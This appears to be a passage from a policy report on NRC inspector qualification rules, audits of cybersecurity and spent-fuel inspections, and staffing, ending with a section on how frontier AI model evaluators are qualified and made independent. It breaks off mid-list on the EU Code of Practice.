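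Skipping the second board is reasonable, because boards ask few technical questions and the inspector has already passed one. But it makes the sign-offs in the new journal more important, because no panel will later ask the inspector to combine what they cover.

Supervisors can also assign inspectors work outside their specialty, but must first check them against the relevant qualification standard. The NRC added guidance on this in 2023. This lets an inspector who is partway through changing specialty do useful work, provided the supervisor can judge whether they know enough about the new subject.

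### Moving to a different reactor

The two-year deadline for learning a new site's reactor type came from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Baseline Inspection Program* (2004). The audit found at least six cases in which inspectors lacked the right training for their plant's reactor type. Four involved senior residents, including one who had trained on boiling-water reactors but worked at a pressurized-water plant.

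Many other inspectors had trained on the right general type but a different manufacturer's design. The NRC hadn't required training on each design because it assumed that reactors of the same general type were basically alike. At one plant, the entire NRC staff had changed, and none of the three new inspectors had trained on its design. The course ran once a year and was full. Two of the inspectors got places in April 2004, more than six months after being assigned to the plant.

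The auditors asked the NRC's 17 technical instructors whether residents should have training specific to their plant's manufacturer, and 15 of the 16 who answered said yes. The instructors teach these courses and may overrate them, but they gave specific reasons. For example, manufacturers use different systems to move the control rods, so an inspector trained on one design might misjudge how operators handle another.

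The auditors did not accept the NRC's initial plan, which was only to consider a change. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2005) records that the steering group chose the two-year deadline that May. The NRC added the deadline to its rules in September.

The deadline lets a region fill a vacancy without waiting for an annual course. But residents stay at a plant for seven years at most, so an inspector could spend more than a quarter of a posting without the right training. The NRC says inspectors should complete the training as soon as feasible, but Appendix D1 doesn't limit the work they can do before then.

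### Missed refreshers and lapsed qualifications

When an inspector misses a refresher deadline, the supervisor must evaluate whether the inspector is still proficient. If so, the inspector can keep inspecting independently while the supervisor requests an extension. Otherwise, the inspector must stop independent inspections until the NRC has approved the extension and the supervisor is satisfied that remedial training has worked.

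A request for an extension has to explain why the inspector missed the training, why the supervisor considers them proficient and what the region will do to make up for the gap. A regional division director can grant an extension of up to a year, twice the limit before 2020. Headquarters must approve longer extensions.

This arrangement keeps a good inspector on the job when a course is full, but it relies on a supervisor who may have nobody else to send. It also requires the supervisor to know that the deadline has passed, which isn't certain. In 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency tracked refreshers informally.

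A qualification can also lapse when someone moves to a job that doesn't involve inspecting reactors and stops taking refresher training. That person can still join a team inspection under the team leader's supervision. To inspect independently again, they must complete the refresher training for their specialty and anything else their supervisor or division director requires, but they don't have to go before another board.

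The rules don't set a maximum absence after which an inspector has to qualify again from the beginning. In 2022 the NRC required returning inspectors to study its revised emergency response program, but the June 2025 chapter doesn't mention that requirement. The supervisor therefore has to work out what else has changed since the inspector left. A list of major changes by year would make that easier and help different regions ask the same of returning inspectors.

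### One inspector over six years

This invented example applies the 2025 rules throughout. Lee qualifies as an operations inspector in May 2024 after training on a pressurized-water reactor.

| Date | What happens | Work Lee may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | She qualifies and becomes a resident at a pressurized-water plant | All operations inspections, independently |
| 2025 | She takes the courses on root cause reports and risk | The same |
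| March 2026 | She transfers to a boiling-water plant and has until March 2028 to take the courses on that reactor type | The same, at the new plant |
| December 2027 | She misses the deadline for her first refreshers | Depends on her supervisor's evaluation |
| January 2028 | Her supervisor finds that she doesn't fully understand the plant's emergency cooling | Supervised work only |
| February 2028 | She completes the boiling-water courses, with an approved extension, and satisfies her supervisor | All operations inspections, independently |
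| 2029 | She repeats her site access training | The same |
| May 2030 | She has until the end of the year to complete her next refreshers | The same |

Lee had planned to take the boiling-water courses in fall 2027. They would also have met her refresher requirement, because the NRC accepts training on another reactor type. But she fell ill, and the next available place was in the new year. Her division director could approve an extension of the refresher deadline because she needed only a few weeks. The extension doesn't postpone her next deadline, because the NRC said in 2020 that it expects inspectors to return to their original schedule.

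Lee could have continued to inspect independently if her supervisor had judged her proficient in January. The supervisor might have discovered the weakness much earlier by evaluating her when she transferred. Instead, she inspected an unfamiliar type of reactor on her own for 21 months while her training record was in order. Appendix D1 requires a special evaluation when an inspector misses a refresher, but not when an inspector moves to a new type of reactor.

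## Cybersecurity inspectors and a subject that keeps changing

Lee needed new training because she moved to a different reactor. A cybersecurity inspector can fall behind without changing jobs, because attackers keep finding new ways into the same equipment.

Since 2009, NRC regulations have required licensees to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. Plants keep these systems off the internet, but a maintenance worker could still bring in malicious software on a laptop or USB stick. Each licensee follows its own cybersecurity plan, which the NRC must approve. All but one of the 55 plants based theirs on a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. The template lists 147 controls, protective measures such as restricting who can log in to a device.

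### The cybersecurity journal

The NRC's *Cybersecurity Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2022), or C14, replaced the first version, from 2015. It has two courses, six study activities and two on-the-job activities. Trainees with a computing degree or an IT certificate can skip the introductory course.

The activities should take 120 to 136 hours. Only about 18 percent of that time is practical work, compared with 60 percent in the operations journal. Most of the rest is reading, which the NRC estimates takes about two hours per document.

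Reading lists for cybersecurity inspectors go out of date quickly. Since 2022 the NRC has revised the inspection procedure, the grading rules and one of the main guides to the controls, so supervisors have to make sure trainees read the new versions.

Some of the activities stay current without being revised. In one, a supervisor or senior inspector gives the trainee several past findings. The trainee decides whether each is more than minor, assigns it a color and compares the answer with the NRC's. These cases can be as recent as last month, unlike the fixed scenarios in the operations journal. Trainees should also attend intelligence briefings on cyber threats when possible.

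In the longer on-the-job activity, the trainee asks an experienced inspector or a contractor how to check that a device's settings protect it. The trainee then judges whether the controls work, compares that judgment with the licensee's and discusses any differences with a supervisor. This is useful practice because the trainee has to commit to an opinion about real equipment. But the two activities take 24 hours at most, so a trainee could complete both during a single inspection and qualify after seeing one plant's network.

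### Two inspectors and one expert

Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10, Cybersecurity* (2026), a team of two regional inspectors and one outside expert spends a week at each plant every three years. They examine three important systems in about 70 hours of inspection.

The regional inspectors also inspect electrical systems, digital instruments and fire protection, so they rely on the contractor's expert for specialist knowledge. The expert can't speak for the NRC, and the inspectors remain responsible for every finding.

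Until the end of 2025, the NRC inspected each plant's cybersecurity every two years, with two contractors on the team. It cut back after a May 2025 executive order to reduce regulatory burdens, and the team no longer has a second expert to question the first one's judgment.

The inspectors will also get less practice, because the change reduces inspections from 27 a year to 19. If the NRC's 24 qualified inspectors shared the work equally, each would take part in about five inspections every three years, down from about seven.

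The procedure gives inspectors two ways to account for new threats. If a plant hasn't changed its designs since the last inspection, they can use the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws, to help choose which equipment to examine. A licensee can also volunteer to run a simulated attack on a test version of its network while the NRC watches. If the test is good enough, the time budgeted for the inspection falls to about 45 hours.

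Inspectors need up-to-date knowledge of attack methods to decide whether the simulated attack was realistic. A test that was convincing in 2022 might leave out a method that attackers commonly use now. A generalist would probably have to ask the contractor whether anything was missing.

### The forum that reviews findings

After every cybersecurity inspection, the NRC holds a Cyber Security Issues Forum to discuss the findings before it issues the report. The inspection team and its branch chief attend, along with headquarters cybersecurity staff and a branch chief or stand-in from each of the other three regions. Other inspectors may attend. Trainees must attend one meeting before they qualify.

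Suppose a team in one region wants to record a weak password as a finding, and a branch chief from another region says inspectors there treated the same problem as minor. The team can then reconsider before the licensee receives the report. This safeguard is useful because the regions have disagreed before about what to record. The forum only advises, though, and the inspection team and its branch chief make the final decision.

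Licensees don't attend the forum. They hear the team's findings on the last day of the inspection, and the findings in the later report may differ. The inspection procedure requires the forum but doesn't explain how it can change a finding.

### The June 2026 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) examined whether the program was robust and could adapt to new threats. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the auditors interviewed NRC staff and contractors, reviewed records of findings and forum meetings, and surveyed licensees. They also followed one inspection, at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, from planning to the final report.

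The 24 qualified inspectors averaged about three years' experience. Some had more than six years, but eight had less than one. From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies, roughly three per inspection, across 73 of the template's controls.

The number of findings has fallen since 2022, although new problems keep appearing at every site. Licensees may have improved, or inspectors may be missing more. The audit doesn't show which, because the auditors didn't test how well inspectors find weaknesses. Their evidence about licensees' opinions is weaker than their evidence about rules and attendance, because only 11 licensees answered the survey.

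The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) had already warned about expertise. It concluded that the inspections generally provided reasonable assurance but that the program faced staffing problems. Defense One (2019) reported that nearly a third of the cybersecurity inspectors would be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal 2020. Retirements may partly explain why the current group is so inexperienced.

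#### Training after qualification

Inspectors told the auditors that they got little training after qualifying, apart from periodic meetings, and that they wanted more. The NRC updates its advanced cybersecurity course as the technology changes, but inspectors who have already passed it don't have to retake it. A trainee in 2026 may therefore learn about attack methods that a colleague who qualified in 2022 never studied.

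The forum could fill some of that gap, because inspectors hear about real problems at other plants. The NRC invites about 80 people to each meeting, but many inspectors are busy with other inspections and attendance is often low. Only four inspectors came to the Beaver Valley forum without being required to.

The NRC's contract also included quarterly online training on inspection techniques, common problems, cybersecurity and digital forensics, but the agency never asked the contractor to develop these sessions because of problems with the contractor's schedule. According to a status report from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency said in 2019 that it would continue routine remote training and was arranging for outside specialists to teach its inspectors. Seven years later, the auditors still described internal refresher training as sporadic.

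#### The case for the program

The OIG nevertheless called the program "fundamentally robust and adaptive". It considered the program robust because the NRC had qualified inspectors, sound processes and enough resources. It considered the program adaptive because the NRC learns from earlier inspections, uses contractors with current expertise, talks often with the industry and updates its advanced course. These practices are good evidence that new information reaches the agency, but weaker evidence that it reaches all 24 inspectors.

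The NRC can make changes quickly. Nine of the 11 licensees surveyed said the agency asked for unnecessary or redundant information in its first document request before an inspection. On February 19, 2026, the NRC trained inspectors on a shorter request, and it finalized the request five days later using their feedback.

### What the refresher rules require

The audit is inconsistent about what inspectors must do to stay qualified. Its background section says they must attend an annual meeting of cybersecurity inspectors and complete at least one cybersecurity inspection every three years. The findings section repeats both requirements, then says that Appendix D1 "does not contain any post-qualification requirements" and only suggests optional training.

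The confusion probably comes from the term "post-qualification", which the NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025) uses for courses that inspectors take once, soon after they qualify. Cybersecurity inspectors have no such courses, but Appendix D1 requires refresher training, which it lists under a separate heading. They must attend the annual meeting and do at least one week of cybersecurity inspection work in each three-year cycle.

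The auditors were still right that the rules require little. Appendix D1 sets a minimum number of training hours for operations inspectors and health physicists, but not for cybersecurity inspectors. An inspector who can't attend the meeting can take a course or give a presentation on cybersecurity instead, and the rules don't set a minimum length for either. An inspector could miss three meetings in a row, give three short talks on a subject they already know, and remain qualified.

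The NRC canceled the meeting in 2025 because of a furlough, so inspectors missed the training that contractors normally give there.

In its July 2026 response, published by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the NRC agreed to update the refresher rules by the end of the year. It plans to record the meeting so that inspectors who miss it can watch selected sessions. The revised Appendix D1 will state that inspectors must either attend the meeting or watch those sessions.

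That would make the content easier to access but would add little to what inspectors already have to do. The OIG originally recommended periodic refresher requirements, but it now says it will close the recommendation once the NRC has clarified the rule about the meeting. Requiring inspectors to retake the updated parts of the advanced course every three years would do more to keep their technical knowledge current.

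The NRC only partly agreed to schedule more training by contractors. It promised to put recordings in its training system, but said budget cuts in fiscal 2027 and 2028 would limit new sessions.

### Different readings of the same control

At Beaver Valley, the auditors watched several discussions between inspectors and the licensee about how to evaluate particular controls. The inspectors evaluated some controls differently than the licensee had expected. Some licensees also complained that inspectors were inconsistent and relied on their own interpretations. Licensees have an interest in contesting findings, so that complaint needs better evidence, but the auditors saw the disagreements at Beaver Valley themselves.

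They blamed the guidance, which lists the controls but doesn't specify how fully a licensee must carry them out or how to judge the result. Licensees often learn what the NRC expects only by talking to its staff, and nobody records those conversations.

Suppose a controller inside a locked cabinet has an unused USB port. NRC rules let a licensee leave out a security control if it can show that an attacker has no way to reach the device. The licensee argues that the lock is enough. The inspector argues that the port should be disabled because maintenance workers open the cabinet twice a year and connect a laptop. They could have had the same disagreement in 2010, and a course on the latest attacks wouldn't settle it. They need an agreed rule for when a locked cabinet is enough to justify leaving out a control.

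Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from unclear guidance. Inspectors told the auditors that most licensees' programs had not changed significantly since 2021. But as technology changes, an inspector can understand a requirement and still not recognize a new way around the protection. Regular technical training would help with that problem, while clearer guidance wouldn't help much.

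Poor attendance at the forum and the missing contractor sessions have more to do with scheduling. Both would be problems in any specialty, but they do more harm where knowledge goes out of date quickly.

#### Why the guidance is vague

The NRC says it set no specific criteria for the controls in order to give licensees flexibility. This is a reasonable way to regulate changing technology. If the NRC had required a particular kind of virus scanner in 2010, licensees might have had to keep using it after better ones became available. A general requirement can last longer, but it leaves more to the inspector's judgment. A 2021 update from the NRC Office of the Inspector General describes a new procedure that went further in this direction, focusing less on compliance and more on how well a licensee's program performs.

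Examples of past decisions could make inspectors more consistent without tying guidance to current technology. The NRC could publish the cabinet case with its date and reasoning, then replace it when circumstances change. Inspectors told the auditors they wanted more examples like this. But the NRC hadn't updated its collection of minor issues since late 2023 and was planning to eliminate it.

In May 2026, the agency instead clarified its rules for deciding whether a cybersecurity problem is more than minor, and made them public (NRC, 2026). The new version includes questions specific to cybersecurity. These changes should help licensees predict what inspectors will record. The NRC didn't require special training on the change. It told the OIG that neither its staff nor the industry wanted further revisions to the main guides. It will review how consistent inspectors have been over the first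 18 months of the new inspection cycle, with a target date of September 30, 2027.

The forum's records could help with that review because the audit doesn't report how often the forum led a team to change a finding, or why. If most changes involve familiar controls, such as passwords and locked cabinets, inspectors probably need clearer guidance. If most involve new equipment or methods of attack, they probably need more technical training.

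## Missing records, unqualified inspectors and the supply of trainees

All of these rules work only if a manager can find out who is qualified for an inspection and enough qualified people are available. Neither has always been true at the NRC. In one region, resident inspectors without the required qualification inspected spent fuel storage for nine years.

### What the 2025 audit found in the records

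From June 2024 to April 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined how the agency tracks its staff's qualifications. The auditors picked 148 people whose jobs require a qualification and looked for proof of it in the NRC's training system and its official document archive. They then asked division directors about everyone whose proof they had not found.

| Result | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
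| Record in the official systems | 85 | 57% |
| Record supplied by a director | 15 | 10% |
| Still in training, according to a director | 41 | 28% |
| No record | 7 | 5% |

Excluding the 41 trainees, who had no final qualification to record, 107 people should have had a record on file. The official systems held one for 79 percent of them. The seven people with no record had years of technical experience and may all have completed the program, but their managers couldn't prove it. The auditors gave no opinion on whether the seven were qualified.

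Most of the sample came from three headquarters divisions whose staff qualify under a separate program for technical and license reviewers, so these percentages don't describe reactor inspectors. The only people in the sample covered by IMC 1245 were security risk analysts in the regions. The auditors also chose the sample by judgment, based on risk and on comments in a staff survey, so it can't show how common the problem is across the agency.

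The survey covered more of the agency. The auditors sent it to 1,973 people, about two-thirds of the staff, but only 26 percent replied, and those unhappy with the record keeping may have been more likely to answer. When asked how they knew a refresher was due, two-thirds of respondents said they kept track themselves, 25 percent said they got no reminder, and 11 percent said they got automatic emails. Respondents could give more than one answer.

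The auditors also asked whether anyone was doing work without the required qualification. That was probably the most important question for safety, but the published audit doesn't include the answers.

#### Why the records were scattered

NRC offices kept records in their own spreadsheets, shared folders and paper files, and some resisted a common system. Training coordinators used to follow each new employee's progress, but the agency eliminated many of their jobs in a downsizing program that began in 2015. The work passed mainly to first-line supervisors, who change jobs often. Directors also told the auditors that tracking got less attention when the agency wasn't hiring much. Slow hiring does mean fewer new trainees to track, but existing staff still need refreshers.

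Scattered records were a particular problem when a region borrowed an inspector from headquarters. The region had no central database, so it confirmed the inspector's qualifications by email, phone or word of mouth. If the colleague who answered didn't know that a refresher was overdue, the region wouldn't find out either.

The auditors found that many licensees keep better control of their training records than the NRC does. These licensees use commercial training software that marks approaching deadlines in yellow or red and emails the people concerned.

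#### What the NRC has changed

The NRC agreed with all three audit recommendations. In its January 2026 response, published by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, it said it was building a central system to record each employee's progress and show when refresher training is due. It planned to have the system working by March 31, 2026, and to revise its five largest qualification programs, including IMC 1245, by September 30. The auditors will close the recommendations only after confirming both. A month before the September deadline, the June 2025 version of IMC 1245 was still current.

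The NRC launched a tool called "Talent Profile" on May 26, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) for April through June. The tool shows all supervisors an employee's qualifications, specialties and past jobs. A region should now be able to look up an inspector it wants to borrow, if someone has entered the right information.

### Unqualified inspectors in Region II

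Missing paperwork doesn't prove that anyone did work they weren't qualified for. In Region II, which covers the Southeast, the inspectors themselves confirmed it.

Licensees first keep spent fuel in deep pools of water. As the pools fill, licensees move some of the fuel into heavy casks and place these on a concrete pad at the plant. The NRC calls each batch of transfers a loading campaign. The casks may stay on the pad for 20 to 60 years, and someone will eventually have to move them, so mistakes in loading or sealing them can matter long afterwards.

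The NRC has a separate qualification for inspecting this work, outside IMC 1245. For example, an inspector needs to understand the certificate for each cask design and the rules on which changes a licensee can make without asking the NRC. A resident can therefore be fully qualified to inspect the reactor but not the casks a few hundred yards away.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry* (2023) found that the region ignored this distinction from 2012 through 2020. The region used its only qualified storage inspector for a plant's first loading campaign and left later campaigns to resident inspectors. Every resident the investigators interviewed who had done this work said they weren't qualified for it.

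#### A correct rule that nobody applied

In January 2013, Region II revised its instructions to require residents inspecting repeat campaigns to be qualified in that area. It also drafted a letter that managers could use to give residents an interim qualification based on their experience, but it never finalized or used the letter. A senior official who had overseen the process since 2015 didn't remember signing any interim qualifications.

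Over the nine years, five senior executives had the authority to correct this. Regional executives told the investigators they knew their approach didn't match NRC policy but believed it met the policy's intent. Several senior officials at headquarters didn't know the residents were unqualified, and one had assumed they held interim qualifications. Each region certifies every year that it has completed its inspection program, but this didn't reveal the problem.

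#### Too few hours as well

The inspection procedure estimated 100 hours for each repeat campaign. The table compares that estimate with the time Region II's residents logged.

| | 2018 | 2019 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loading campaigns | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Casks loaded | 59 | 64 | 123 |
| Hours expected | 1,400 | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| Hours logged | 231 | 273 | 504 |
| Share of expected hours | 17% | 23% | 19% |

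The inquiry gives slightly lower shares, 15 and 20 percent, for the individual years, but the figures above follow from its totals. Either way, the residents logged about a fifth of the expected time.

The NRC uses such estimates for planning and doesn't consider them a measure of an inspector's performance. An experienced inspector may finish early, and work done for another inspection can sometimes count. But some of these inspections took less than ten hours. The agency's executive director for operations told the investigators that it didn't seem possible to meet all the requirements in the time logged.

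The residents' accounts support this. One was the only resident at the plant during a campaign and couldn't spare enough time from inspecting the reactor to cover it. A regional employee said the inspections before 2021 "were purely a walkdown of the pad". An inspector who only walks around the pad can't see how workers chose the fuel, lifted the cask or welded it shut.

#### What qualified inspectors found

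Region II began following the national policy on January 1, 2021. It had nobody training for the storage qualification until 2022, so it borrowed four qualified inspectors from headquarters and one from Region I. They helped with most of the region's 16 repeat-campaign inspections in 2021 and 2022.

The qualified inspectors found six violations and at least 12 minor problems. At one plant, the licensee had omitted the maximum lifting height for a cask from its procedures. An NRC employee familiar with the inspections said most of the violations had existed before 2021.

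This is good evidence that the earlier inspections missed things, but it doesn't show how much the qualification mattered, because the new inspectors also covered all five main subjects, including welding and cranes, while the earlier inspections covered only one or perhaps a few. A qualified inspector with ten hours might have missed the same problems. The inquiry doesn't include the number of violations the residents had found, which would have made the comparison more useful.

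The investigators found no immediate safety concern. But when they reported in February 2023, the NRC still hadn't properly inspected many of the casks that licensees loaded during those years.

#### The agency's response

The NRC's executive director told the investigators that sending inspectors out without the right qualifications was unacceptable, and that a region needs documented approval from headquarters to depart from policy. When the NRC released its *Staff Response To The Office Of The Inspector General’s Special Inquiry* in August 2023, Region II had been using qualified inspectors for more than two and a half years.

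The NRC had also made the rule easier to follow. In March 2020 it accepted a staff team's recommendation to create a shorter "cross-qualification" for people who had already qualified as reactor inspectors. Residents with full-time jobs had little chance to complete a second program, which was a likely reason for the problem. The cross-qualification addressed this but didn't give them more time for the inspections.

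### Missing evidence for research-reactor inspectors

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Inspections* (2024) covers the small research reactors that universities and other institutions run. The auditors checked five inspectors' files and, in each case, couldn't verify that the inspector had met three of the six requirements for training after qualification. The inspectors said they had attended meetings with colleagues, done joint inspections and read the relevant documents, but nobody had kept a record. Some managers thought records were unnecessary because inspectors stayed proficient by working together.

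The managers may have been right about those five people, who worked in a small group, but a new manager would have had no way to check. The files also lacked the director's signature on two forms giving credit for earlier experience, and they had no record that anyone had evaluated the experience of one inspector who had been exempt from the whole program.

The audit also found 23 errors in the data for 63 inspections, most of them hours that staff had charged to the wrong activity. Managers who see an unusually low total, like those in Region II, should therefore ask the inspector what happened before concluding that they skipped the work.

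### How many trainees a two-year program needs

A region short of qualified inspectors will be tempted to send whoever is available. Regions need to plan ahead to avoid this, because a new trainee may take two years to qualify fully.

Suppose an agency needs 200 qualified inspectors. Trainees take 24 months to qualify, but one in five drops out, on average halfway through. The average trainee therefore spends 1.8 years in the program. To keep all 200 posts filled, the agency needs this many trainees at any time:

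trainees = posts × yearly departure rate ÷ share who finish × average years in training

If 10 percent of inspectors leave each year, that gives 200 × 0.10 ÷ 0.8 × 1.8 = 45 trainees. The table shows other departure rates, assuming one mentor can look after two trainees. All the numbers are illustrative, and the results are rounded up.

| Inspectors leaving each year | Trainees starting each year | Trainees in the program | Mentors needed | Mentors as a share of inspectors |
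| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13 | 23 | 12 | 6% |
| 10% | 25 | 45 | 23 | 12% |
| 15% | 38 | 68 | 34 | 17% |
| 20% | 50 | 90 | 45 | 23% |

At a departure rate of 20 percent, nearly a quarter of the inspectors have to be mentors. If each trainee takes up a fifth of a mentor's time, 90 trainees take up the time of 18 full-time inspectors. The agency then has to do fewer inspections, hire more people or give its trainees less attention.

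A sudden rise in departures is harder to deal with than a steady high rate. Suppose the agency has been losing 5 percent of its 200 inspectors a year and qualifying ten trainees a year to replace them. Departures then jump to 15 percent. In the first year it loses 30 inspectors and gains ten, which leaves 180. In the second it loses 27 and gains ten, which leaves 163. Even if the agency enrolls a larger class on the day departures jump, nobody in that class qualifies until those two years are over. The larger class also needs many more mentors while inspectors are leaving.

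If the same training took only 18 months, the agency would need about 34 trainees instead of 45 at a departure rate of 10 percent. But it would still have to qualify 20 people a year, and each might need just as much of a mentor's time. Recently retired inspectors could do some of the mentoring.

The NRC has had this problem in small specialties. Its Office of the Inspector General cited a 2021 audit of the inspectors who check that licensees can account for their nuclear material. According to the audit, there were few of these inspectors, new ones could take more than two years to qualify, and the agency had no plan for qualifying people faster if it needed to. In a group that small, two retirements in the same year could leave a gap the NRC couldn't fill until the next class of trainees finished.

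### Staffing and inspections since May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which called for a broad reform of the NRC. It required the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had already required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect. The cuts in inspection hours that the commissioners approved in March 2026 followed from both.

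#### People leaving the agency

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Nuclear Power* in September 2026. The report found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff from July 2024 through June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. That period started ten months before the executive order, so the order can't explain the whole loss. NRC officials also blamed competition from industry.

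The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the bonus power, giving 18 people a total of $335,000 for performance. Officials said that before using the other powers, they needed to finish a reorganization and work out which staff the agency lacked. The NRC has repeatedly delayed the planning tool for identifying those gaps and now expects to finish it by the end of 2026.

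The NRC reported 357 departures and 72 hires from October 2025 through June 2026. Departures fell from 173 in January through March to 68 in April through June, while hires rose from 10 to 55. But the totals include temporary staff, and about 50 summer interns started in those last three months, so few of the new hires were likely to be future inspectors.

These totals don't separate inspectors from license reviewers, but the NRC's staffing figures by office give a rough idea of the difference. From April 19 to May 16, 2026, the four regional offices, which do most of the inspecting, used the equivalent of about 566 full-time employees. Their budget allowed for 672, so they were 16 percent short. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which handles reactor licensing but also runs the inspection program, was 10 percent short.

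Regional offices also employ managers and support staff, so the gap for inspectors could be larger or smaller than 16 percent. The comparison still matters because GAO's report focused on an expected rise in applications for advanced reactors, and an agency that hires mainly for licensing could remain short of inspectors even as its total staff recovers.

The NRC recruits some new staff through an 18-month apprenticeship that gives people at the start of their careers a broad introduction to the agency's work. The 2026 class was due to arrive in July. An apprentice in that class who began the inspector program only after finishing the apprenticeship might not be fully qualified until early 2030.

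#### Inspections and findings

The NRC didn't finish all of its 2025 inspections. Most of the government shut down for 43 days from October 1, and regional specialists couldn't make their scheduled visits, although resident inspectors stayed at their plants. The agency did some of the missed inspections later or remotely and completed 95.9 percent of its baseline inspection program for the year, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) for January through March.

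The number of findings fell much further, by 39 percent, from 489 in 2024 to 299 in 2025. The missed inspections are unlikely to explain most of that. As with the fall in cybersecurity findings, the figures can't show whether plants had fewer problems or inspectors recorded fewer of them. Later years will be even harder to compare because the NRC issued new screening criteria in April 2026, which it expects to reduce the number of findings that inspectors record.

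In the first half of 2026, staff spent 84,457 hours on baseline inspections, about 8 percent less than half the 2025 total. The leaner program started on July 1, so these figures don't show its effect.

Fewer inspection hours reduce the number of inspectors the NRC needs, which could offset some of the departures. But they give trainees less inspection work to learn from. The engineering inspection now happens every three years, so a trainee could spend the full 24 months at one plant without seeing one. Supervisors will have to send more trainees to other sites. The commissioners have also told the staff to study whether the NRC could do its cybersecurity inspections without contractors by 2029, which would mean finding or training its own experts.

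A letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of all the changes on safety and independent oversight. The concern is reasonable because the NRC is changing what inspectors do, how many hours they have and where they sit in the organization while it is losing experienced staff. If inspections get worse, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

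### Controls a manager can check

The first control is a single register of who is qualified for what. Each entry should give the specialty, the date of qualification, any limits on the person's work and the date of the next refresher, with a link to the signed certificate. Offices can keep their own spreadsheets, but the register should be the only official record. A manager can test it by choosing 20 inspectors at random and checking how many of their certificates can be found within a few minutes. In the 2025 audit, some certificates were found only after a request to a division director.

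A register wouldn't have been enough in Region II, where regional executives knew that their approach departed from policy. The agency also needs to stop managers from assigning unqualified people. The NRC already plans inspections and assigns inspectors in one computer system, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's research-reactor audit. That system could compare the procedure with the inspector's entry in the register and block the assignment if they didn't match, for example if a manager tried to send a resident without the required qualification to inspect a cask-loading campaign.

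Managers will sometimes need an exception to the block on inspection assignments, such as when an inspector falls ill the day before a campaign. A more senior manager could override the block by giving a reason and an end date, and the system could notify headquarters automatically. Headquarters would then notice if one region asked for the same exception 14 times in a year. The NRC's description of its new tracking system, published by its Office of the Inspector General, includes progress records and refresher deadlines but doesn't mention such a block.

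Automatic reminders should go to both the inspector and the supervisor, early enough to book a course. For a refresher that runs only a few times a year, that might mean six months ahead. If the deadline passes, the system should prompt the supervisor for the proficiency evaluation that IMC 1245 requires, and block independent work until the supervisor records the result. When a supervisor changes jobs, the reminders should go to the replacement.

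A manager should also check qualifications by starting from finished inspections. The auditors in 2025 started from people's jobs and checked whether they held the matching qualification. In Region II, that method would have found no problem with the residents, because they were qualified for their official jobs. A better test is to take ten recent inspection reports, list who carried out each procedure, and check whether that person was qualified for it on that date. The manager can also compare the hours spent with the estimate, and ask about any inspection that took a small fraction of it.

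## How frontier-model evaluators are judged competent today

As of late 2026, there is no widely accepted qualification for people who test frontier AI models, so nobody could check the testers' qualifications for ten evaluations the way a manager can check the inspectors' qualifications for ten NRC inspection reports. Most existing rules apply to the organizations that do the testing or to how they do it.

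### Who tests the models

AI companies have largely been responsible for evaluating their own technology, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so she has a commercial interest in more outside testing.

Governments test some models too. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month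 before release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026).

Outside organizations that test frontier models include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Staff from all three contributed to the proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators who see non-public information usually work under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what comes out.

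Each of these employers decides whom to hire, how to train them and when to let them work alone. Some may do this carefully, but they publish little about it. Anyone can read the NRC's operations journal and learn that a trainee has to spend about 80 hours on two plant systems. An outsider judging an AI evaluator mostly has to rely on the employer's reputation and past reports.

Some evaluators may soon work in conditions more like a resident inspector's. In September 2026, several frontier AI companies called for "embedding" outside evaluators within companies. More than 100 researchers and other specialists responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a frontier AI company couldn't own or govern the evaluation organization, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.

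These conditions protect the organization's independence, but they do less to protect the independence of an evaluator who spends every day with the developer's staff. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most because of this risk. The letter also calls for companies to embed several organizations, each with deep technical expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements. This is a sensible safeguard in a field that has no qualification for evaluators, because when two of them disagree about the same model, readers know that one may be wrong.

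### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail about evaluators. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

A company that signs must use evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk, such as biological weapons. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

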